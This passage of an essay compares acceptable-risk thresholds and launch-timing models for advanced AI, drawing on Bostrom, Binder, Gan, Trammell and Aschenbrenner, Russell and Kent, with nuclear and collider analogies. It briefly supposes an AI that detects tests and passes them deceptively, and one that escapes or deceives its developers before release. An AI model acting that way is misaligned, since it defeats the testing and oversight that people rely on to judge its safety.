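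Whether China would take part is uncertain. At the Shenzhen meetings, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the state-run Global Times had dismissed the American proposals as a way for US companies to protect their market dominance (*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei admits that getting China's cooperation would be difficult. One expert thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War (CNA, *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggests that competing incentives make a slowdown unlikely.

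David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, questions what the winner of the AI race would get. He argues that people who hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those who do not, but that the AI will then decide how to use the money and power. He wants enforceable international limits and thinks the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, his interviewer Henri Mattila replies that heavy regulation tends to halt innovation and concentrate power in the best-connected companies. Mattila puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict basic freedoms, but he supports strict international controls on nuclear weapons, so he and Krueger disagree largely about whether AI is that dangerous.

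### A delay, a bad pause and a permanent ban

"Slowing AI" can mean anything from a few extra months of testing to never building superintelligence. If AI would end all death, the costs to people now alive differ enormously:

| Restraint | Lives lost while waiting | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | About 7.8 points |
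| For ever | Everyone now alive, eventually | About 97 points, on Bostrom's simplest model |

Altman's and Amodei's proposals fall near the top of this table. Tegmark's prohibition could last months or decades, depending on how soon scientists and the public were satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence after a very long wait. Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" covers all these proposals without distinguishing between them.

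A badly designed pause can delay the benefits of AI as much as a good one and achieve nothing. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does not reduce the danger, or research might move to secret programmes and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. And if the pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

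Ball worries that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that a poor definition could ban a system that solves mathematics along with one that takes over the world. He also argues that researchers would have to build at least parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. If only an approved group could do so, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. Tegmark answers that the law needs no definition. It could require a company to show independent experts that the harms are acceptably small, as the law does for medicines. Ball objects that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation rules work by setting standards for engines and other parts, whereas AI has no such standards yet.

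A temporary pause might also become permanent. On Bostrom's figures, a permanent ban would be almost as great a loss as extinction for people now alive. A one-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent therefore has to cut the risk by about 1.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.78. If a later government repealed the ban after 20 years, the same 1% chance would add only about 0.14 points to the required cut. Someone who cares whether humanity survives would also consider a ban much less bad than extinction, because people living under it could still lift it.

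The people in charge might keep finding reasons to delay the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps wanting to wait a little longer. They may also tend to be neither very old nor very sick, so each new generation of them can put the launch off again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and that the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or a strong international body. A leader who uses a few months' advantage for extra safety work runs little risk of endless delay, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide treaty could allow a much longer pause, but if it lasted too long, there would be no country outside the treaty where work could continue.

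## Deciding how long to wait when waiting makes AI safer

Most of the calculations so far compare launching AI now with never launching it. A third option is to wait, as a patient might put off a dangerous operation until surgeons get better at it. If safety research lowers the risk from AI each year, someone who would accept a 10% risk when the only alternative is never having AI might still refuse it today. Their threshold is then the risk at which another year of waiting stops being worthwhile.

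### When another year stops paying

Suppose people face a background risk of h a year until the launch, and the risk p that the launch ends in catastrophe shrinks at a rate of k a year. After t years, the chance of coming through both dangers is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer lowers p at a rate of kp a year. It also exposes people to the background risk, which costs them h × (1 − p) a year, because only a successful launch would have been worth living to see. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

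p = h/(h + k).

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. With h at 2.5% a year, roughly the ordinary mortality of someone with 40 years left, and k at 20%, they should launch when the risk reaches 11%. If k is 50%, they should hold out for 4.8%. (These are continuous rates, so a k of 20% lowers the risk by about 18% over a full year.)

The reasoning goes back to Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In this model, a superintelligence with the right goals ends all other existential dangers, and one with the wrong goals kills everyone. Bostrom summarizes Binder's result as saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, h. The chance of success, 1 − p, improves at a proportional rate of kp/(1 − p), and setting that equal to h gives the rule above.

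In Binder's model, if the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch AI is when its risk reaches about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher background risk than humanity does. If that background risk were 1% a year, the government would launch when the AI risk was still about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore make the world more dangerous, if it lowered the AI risk enough to tempt such a government to launch but not enough to make the launch worthwhile for everyone else.

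### Individual death or extinction

The value of h depends on whose survival matters to the person deciding. If they want to live to see a successful launch, h includes death from cancer, heart disease and old age. If they care only whether humanity survives, h includes only dangers that could end humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If the risk from those dangers is 0.01% a year and k is 20%, the rule gives 0.05% instead of 11%.

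| What h counts | h per year | Launch at, if k = 20% | Launch at, if k = 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 10% and k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death, spread evenly over 40 years | 2.5% | 11% | 4.8% | None |
| Ordinary death at today's rate | 0.78% | 3.8% | 1.5% | About 5 years |
| Existential dangers other than AI | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.02% | About 26 years |

The middle row matters because a 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short wait. Using it means giving everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, but much of the world is young and most of those deaths are decades away. At a constant 2.5%, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at today's rate.

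Many people care about both their own survival and humanity's. If humanity's survival matters to someone about ten times as much as living to see the launch, their combined background risk is a little over 0.2% a year. If k is 20%, they should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to roughly 1%. So a threshold between 1% and 10% can come from caring about oneself and humanity, without any special aversion to risk.

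### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom uses almost the same rule for people now alive. His break-even figure of 97% compared an immediate launch with none at all, and the option of waiting lowers it a great deal. With ordinary mortality at 2.5% a year and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success, he calculates these delays:

| Risk falls each year by | Starts at 1% | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
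|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

At a starting risk of 1%, waiting is hardly ever worthwhile. At higher risks, the longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

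Häggström objects that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's model at a 95% risk of doom, but this is true only if waiting would make AI no safer. If that risk fell by 10% a year, the optimal wait would be 15.5 years. The risk remaining at launch can still be alarming. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal wait is about nine years, and launching then has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

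The high mortality figure shortens many of these waits. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using actual death rates lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest therefore depends partly on using a near-term death rate about three times the actual one.

Discounting also favours waiting longer. At a rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the distant centuries after a launch count for less. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good, people lose more by postponing it, and the 2.6-year wait falls to zero even with discounting. If the improvement in quality of life is large enough, a higher discount rate favours launching sooner, because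 people are impatient for the better life.

Bostrom also calculates the risk remaining at the best time to launch, using a version of the model that includes discounting, better lives after launch and diminishing value for extra years. When the starting risk is 50% or more, the remaining risk is about 21% if safety improves by 10% a year, 4% if it improves by 50%, and 1.3% if it improves by 90%. On these assumptions, someone who insists on a threshold between 1% and 10% must either expect very fast progress in safety research or accept a longer wait than the model recommends.

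### Reaching the machine first, then pausing

A year of safety work may achieve more once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Until then, they must study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the years before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between its completion and its full release. In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

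If developers already had AGI with a 20% risk, the best pause in these scenarios would last 1.3 years. At 5% it would last 3.6 months, and at 1% it would be best not to pause. These lengths come almost directly from Bostrom's assumptions that rapid safety progress ends after 3.6 months and fairly rapid progress after 1.3 years. They show that a pause should last as long as the fast progress does, but nobody knows how long that will be.

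Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the earlier stage as well. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk is 20% today, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. Waiting the ten years and then pausing for 3.6 months leaves a risk of about 8.3%. Building AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years leaves about 10.5%. In the model, the second plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is better because launching nine years sooner outweighs the two extra percentage points of risk.

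Someone concerned only with extinction would choose differently. At a background extinction risk of 0.01% a year, waiting nine years adds less than 0.1 percentage points of risk and lowers the risk from AI by two percentage points.

The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If people expected ordinary medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks they might do better to delay the launch for 50 years to allow more safety work. Nearly everyone could expect to live that long, and they would lose no more by waiting than they would in a ten-year pause now. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter. He considers a sudden rise in mortality more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments need trials and time to spread.

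### Letting tests decide

Developers may not know how dangerous their system is when they finish it. In another of Bostrom's models, the true risk at the start has seven equally likely values, from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and they use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. In one scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk started at 1% and 8.9 years if it started at 99%, whereas a launch date fixed in advance would make the wait the same in both cases.

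Tests can make the launch earlier or later. In one scenario, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3, and the risk falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. The decision-maker is better off in both, but the gains are small, at most 3.6%, because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

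He also assumes that dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might pass every time, and developers would then be most confident about launching the most dangerous systems. Tests are also useless if a company will launch regardless of the results because it has promised its investors a release date.

### When the danger starts before launch

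Bostrom's timing models assume that an AI does no harm until it is launched. Gan assumes instead that danger grows throughout development, and asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk and to limit the delay. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control.

Gan considers the period between an AI that can do all of software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. What it learns about safety makes all its later models less dangerous. The regulator allows a delay of at most 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.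 It also limits the total hazard across three companies to about 4.9% a month.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for that cap, so researchers have to halve its hazard almost six times. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main case and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take just over 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the 30-month deadline.

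Gan finds a plan that works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then develops AI at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep that pace with an eighth of the total instead of half and put the rest into safety. Even at 69% productivity, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

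An 8% risk is a great improvement, but it would exceed a 5% threshold. The cap alone would allow a 77% risk if a company stayed at the limit for all 30 months.

Gan's results also count against the advice to hurry first and pause later. In the main case, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. No later pause does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. A later pause is better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn early stops being useful for stronger systems. The best pause then begins in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

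The disagreement depends on how much danger builds up before release and how much easier safety research becomes with the finished system, and nobody yet knows either. Bostrom's numbers imply that safety research is at least eleven times as fast for the first few months, far more than the threefold gain Gan considers. If an unreleased AI can escape or deceive its developers, hurrying to build one to study it is much riskier than in Bostrom's model.

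### Slowing down without getting safer

If a pause does not make AI safer, k is zero in the simple rule, and every month of waiting is a loss. Gan calculates the effects of several policies if safety research achieved nothing.

Limiting computing power so that AI development takes a year longer would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend more time with each dangerous system. Requiring companies to do their research with 21-month-old models would raise it by 16.8 points, because this slows development most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

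A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points. The first system is not very dangerous, and the company comes back with more computing power, so it gets through the later stages faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. But the early pause helps only if catching up quickly isn't itself dangerous.

### Growing faster to escape danger sooner

Some economists think faster progress can be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* argued that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but end this period sooner. But Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth added danger quickly and returns to research diminished rapidly.

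The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the argument precise. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level. The total hazard over all time is

X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). The faster technology advances, the less time people spend at each dangerous level. If 20 years at a hazard of 0.5% a year lie between us and safety, the risk is about 9.5%, and getting through in ten years cuts it to about 4.9%. If progress stopped while the hazard was above zero, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

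As in Jones's growth model, people also value survival more relative to consumption as they get richer, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and fall later, like pollution in a country that industrialises and then cleans up.

In this model, the argument for moving faster holds however high the peak danger is, because moving faster also shortens the time spent at the peak. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* had thought the argument would fail if the peak were high enough. It does fail if the danger comes from taking each new step, because each step is just as dangerous when people take it sooner, and more dangerous if they needed the time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous.

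They also give an example in which safety improves over time, whatever the level of technology. In that case, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. If research on controlling AI needs years of human work, AI is more like this example than their main model. Their main result concerns faster progress in everything at once, but AI could easily advance faster than the knowledge needed to control it.

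Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of their paper that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this as a case against slowing down almost anything. But it also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if running more of them at once makes each more dangerous. Even if the safest growth rate is above zero, the current rate isn't necessarily too low.

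The benefit of speed can also be small. In one simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the break-even rule, the jump is worth a one-time extinction risk of at most 1.1%. If AI brought the jump at a 5% risk, humanity would be less likely to survive than without it.

Their argument about wealth assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier draft, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy as a single decision by the whole world to maximise its well-being. *Summary: High risk, low reward* sets out the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the danger in the draft comes from consumption, when technology is the more likely cause. The 2024 version addresses Thorstad's objection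 by allowing technology itself to raise the hazard. Shulman's objection still applies, and the two economists say that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics, asteroids and similar dangers add only about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence.

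McAleese is more concerned about new technologies such as engineered viruses. He puts their combined risk at about 8% this century, close to the 10% he uses for AI. A safe superintelligence could protect people from these technologies, which is a reason to build it first. But spread evenly over the century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, so a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced AI risk by one percentage point. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies too, giving AI researchers more time without leaving people exposed to those dangers.

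Under his guess, whether people who care only about their own survival should wait depends on the death rate they assume. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, Bostrom's 2.5% annual mortality means that deaths during a year of waiting lower their chance of survival by 1.25 percentage points, so they should launch immediately. At today's death rate the reduction is 0.4 points, and they should wait.

### Nobody knows how fast waiting helps

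All these timing calculations need a rate at which AI gets safer. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's own figure, 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month, comes from working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good safety regime could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. McAleese's guess starts at only about 2% of the risk each year. Putting the different rates into the simple rule gives very different thresholds:

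| Assumed safety progress | Launch at, if h = 2.5% | Launch at, if h = 0.78% | Launch at, if h = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's starting rate, about 2% a year | 56% | 28% | 0.5% |
| Bostrom's "moderate" rate, 10% a year | 19% | 6.9% | 0.09% |
| Gan's main case, 8.3% a month | 2.4% | 0.75% | 0.01% |

For someone who counts only ordinary death, the threshold can be far above 10% or close to 1%, depending on how fast safety work reduces the risk. The threshold for someone who counts only extinction stays below 1% as long as safety work removes at least about 1% of the risk each year.

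That last result requires waiting to be able to remove nearly all the danger. Suppose some of it, f, would remain however long people worked, perhaps because nobody can fully check a mind much cleverer than their own. The rule then becomes

p = (h + k × f)/(h + k).

If f is 5% and k is 20%, a person who counts only extinction should launch when the risk from AI falls to about 5.05%, instead of 0.05%. Anyone who insisted on 1% would wait forever. If the other dangers never went away, humanity would eventually die waiting, so in Binder's model it is always best to launch eventually, however dangerous AI is. But if people could make the world safe without superintelligence, and the total risk from all other dangers from now on were only 3%, never launching would be safer than accepting the 5%.

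Uncertainty about how fast safety research will reduce the risk is often a reason to wait briefly and find out. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and research is equally likely to halve it each year or to achieve nothing. A one-year pause would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points on average, while 0.7% of people would die during that year at today's death rate, so the pause is worth trying. If the research achieves nothing, people who care only about their own survival should then launch, because another year would bring more deaths and no extra safety. This plan works only if they can tell whether the research is succeeding.

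Better measurement would also reduce how much customers lose to caution. In Gan's model, a regulator who has to allow for safety research being only 69% as productive as assumed must impose the plan under which customers lose 13% of five years' services. If evidence ruled out productivity below the assumed level, the regulator could keep the same two promises with a different plan, under which customers would lose 4.1%.

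## Testing the case for limits far below 1%

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks even a 1% risk is far too high. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports his reasoning. If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, Russell says, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

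That ratio fits a yearly risk of about 0.1%, or roughly 10% spread over a century. If the same 10% fell within the next ten years, the risk from AI would be one million to ten million times his limit.

### Reactors, refineries and rockets

The acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown that Russell starts from varies. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, it is one in a million a year, ten times the figure he gave Whitworth. His limit for extinction risk varies less. In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put it at about one in 100 million a year and compared it with the danger from asteroids. He seems to derive this limit mainly from asteroids and to use reactors as an illustration. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level would probably be "zero", which no activity can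 meet.

Both of his reactor figures are stricter than the ones regulators use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of about one in 10,000 a year for severe damage to a reactor's core and one in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactivity. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a one in ten million chance of a meltdown each year, there would be one about every 25,000 years, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened within 32 years.

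Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. Based on the American benchmark for core damage, the limit for extinction would be one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. Over a century, the risk would add up to 0.1% to 0.01%, well below Aaronson's 2%.

The factor of 10 to 100 allows more risk from AI than a limit set in proportion to deaths would. If a terrible meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many. A proportional limit would therefore fall from one in ten million for the meltdown to one in 8 trillion for extinction.

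Other industries also set limits far below 2%, and for far smaller disasters. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) for MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The paper puts the highest risk that well-run oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death a year. An average American has about the same risk of dying in a car crash each year. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the odds and volunteer.

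Over a century, the refinery limit adds up to about a 1% chance that one person dies, while Aaronson would accept about a 2% chance that everyone dies.

### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that researchers sometimes accept a non-negligible chance of causing extinction. The most famous case is the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, Robert Oppenheimer had considered what he called the "terrible possibility" that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea fuse, and that the reaction might spread until it burned the whole planet.

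Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that a nuclear fire in the atmosphere would go out. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their explanation that burning air always loses more energy as radiation than the reactions supply. By the time of the Trinity test, the physicists were confident enough for Enrico Fermi to take joke bets on whether it would end all life.

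In a report setting out the calculation, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they ended by saying that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. Häggström finds OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 eerily similar. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released the model.

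Häggström presents the physicists' caveat as a doubt that the project overrode, but the report dates from 1946, the year after the test. It is therefore better evidence that some doubt remained than that anyone ignored a written warning.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. He told her he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. People sometimes misquote this limit as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter. Tegmark now wants AI companies to calculate their own "Compton constant".

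The figure is worthless as an estimate. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, wrote in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later suggested that Compton had made the number up. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who had asked Bethe about the figure, still takes it seriously as a threshold. Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Compton never corrected Buck's account, though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future.

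If Compton meant it, he was weighing the risk against the large benefit of getting the bomb before Nazi Germany did. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone came to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed far more people than that in an average week. Compton told Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than "drawing the final curtain on mankind", so he evidently thought extinction much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

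### The collider that might have killed 120 people

Kent wrote his paper because of a later scare. In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that well-supported theory ruled this out. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

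One group used evidence from the stars to calculate that the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run was below one in 50 million. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

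The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it with two ordinary principles of risk analysis. People usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. If both hold, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

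He added that the physicists had calculated upper bounds on the risk, and that the true risk might be zero. An upper bound reassures people only if they would accept a risk of exactly that size.

One group of physicists also overlooked that its bound of one in 50 million applied to each ten-year run. The group said the bound made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, but over 50 million such runs it allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

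To find a better limit, Kent looked at British rules for burying radioactive waste. The yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to stay below one in 100,000, and operators had to keep working on it until it was below one in a million. An accident of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths and the stricter figure, and scaled the limit to the world's population:

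10^(−6) × 5/(6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^(−15) a year.

He thought an acceptable risk of extinction should be far below even that. If he had started from the mandatory ceiling of one in 100,000, the resulting limit would have been ten times higher, which hardly matters at this scale.

### The limits in one unit

Some of these limits apply to a single gamble and others to each year. The table converts them all into a chance of extinction over a century, assuming that yearly risks stay constant and that people take the gamble only once.

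| Limit | As stated | Over a century | How many times stricter than 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2%, once | 2% | – |
| Russell's method, from the US core-damage benchmark | One in 100,000 to one in a million a year | 0.1% to 0.01% | 20 to 200 |
| Compton | Three in a million, once | 0.0003% | 6,700 |
| Russell, looser figure | One in 100 million a year | 0.0001% | 20,000 |
| Russell, stricter figure | One in a billion a year | 0.00001% | 200,000 |
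| Kent, counting people now alive | Far below 10^(−15) a year | Far below 10^(−13) | More than 200 billion |

A limit stated per century can sound looser than it is. Keeping the risk of extinction below 0.001% a century means keeping it below one in ten million a year, the figure Russell gives for a nuclear meltdown.

Every limit in the table is at least 20 times stricter than Aaronson's, but they differ by a factor of billions. They depend on how one extrapolates from the tolerable risk of an accident that kills a few people to the tolerable risk of one that kills everybody, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

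### What the risk buys

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But a passenger who was bleeding to death and would otherwise wait an hour for the bridge might well accept.

Kent calls the criticism that his limits leave out benefits "partially fair", but answers that his figure of 120 deaths already allows for them, because nobody would trade 120 lives for what the collider could teach us, valuable as that was. This is a good answer for a physics experiment. But AI's supporters expect it to save millions of lives a year, so people may judge such a trade very differently for AI.

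His method can handle that. Ask how many certain deaths AI's benefits would be worth, and divide by the 8 billion people alive now:

| Certain deaths one would accept for AI's benefits | Equivalent risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 120 | One in 67 million |
| 10,000 | One in 800,000 |
| 1 million | One in 8,000 |
| 80 million | 1% |
| 160 million | 2% |

Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and no country has given up cars. Someone who thinks AI would be worth a one-time loss of about that many lives should accept an extinction risk of about one in 8,000. That is much looser than Russell's limit and 160 times stricter than Aaronson's. Under Kent's two principles, these figures are the most a person should accept, because extinction is at least as bad as the certain deaths it is compared with.

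A threshold of 2% requires benefits worth 160 million lives. Ending ageing might provide that much, since about 62 million people die each year, but curing a few diseases would not. Most of the growth in Jones's model would also fall short, unless one is willing to trade lives for wealth on a huge scale.

Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the benefits don't require AGI, though Barnett would dispute this. If Russell is right, only the benefits AGI would add beyond those of specialised tools can count in favour of taking the risk.

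### Can anyone prove a risk of one in a billion?

Suppose experts conclude that an AI is perfectly safe, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they are wrong, and if they are, the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. The overall risk is then one in 100,000. To get it down to one in 100 million, the experts could make such a mistake only once in a million assessments.

The collider physicists could cite 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays striking the Moon as evidence of safety, but there is no comparable natural evidence for superintelligence. Even the collider bounds depended on assumptions about how strangelets would behave, and one group withdrew its reassuring comments after Kent criticised them.

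Russell admits that "safe" is harder to define for AI than for a plane, because people can use AI in so many ways. He proposes red lines that an AI must never cross, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Inspectors could look for such behaviour, but an AI that had never crossed a red line could still carry an extinction risk far above one in 100 million.

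People who favour strict limits reply that the developer is responsible for proving safety. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), developers in mature high-risk industries have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. MIRI adds that such industries don't begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety to the required standard. This position is consistent, but it means that a limit of one in 100 million amounts, for now, to a ban on superintelligence, and supporters of the limit need to defend it as a ban.

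Even an international ban might not meet Compton's limit. MIRI guesses that a ban would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from a 5% risk, that leaves 0.005% to 0.05%, or 17 to 170 times Compton's limit. The essay concedes that humanity probably cannot reach his standard. If every available policy fails a test, a government cannot use the test to choose among them, though it can use it to see how far outside normal practice they all are.

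NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell, at a summit in New Delhi, asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Limits on smaller disasters are easier to check, because regulators could learn from experience whether AI was causing too many power cuts or cyberattacks, but they can't learn that way whether the risk of extinction is too high.

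### Ten million years for one percentage point

One can reach a very strict limit without comparing AI to other hazards. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers technology in general and estimates how many people might one day live in other star systems.

Our supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has around 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could be alive at a time. Each second of delay in settling these stars would then lose more than 10^13 possible lives. With minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 possible lives a second.

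Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept delay to reduce the risk of extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it.

Let L be the number of years the future could last and s the chance of reaching it. A delay of D years that raises this chance by Δ breaks even when

s × L = (s + Δ) × (L − D), which gives D = L × Δ/(s + Δ).

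If the future could last a billion years and success is otherwise nearly certain, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 10 million years. If the chance of success is only 50%, the same reduction would justify a delay of about 20 million years. Bostrom estimated "over 10 million years" and concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

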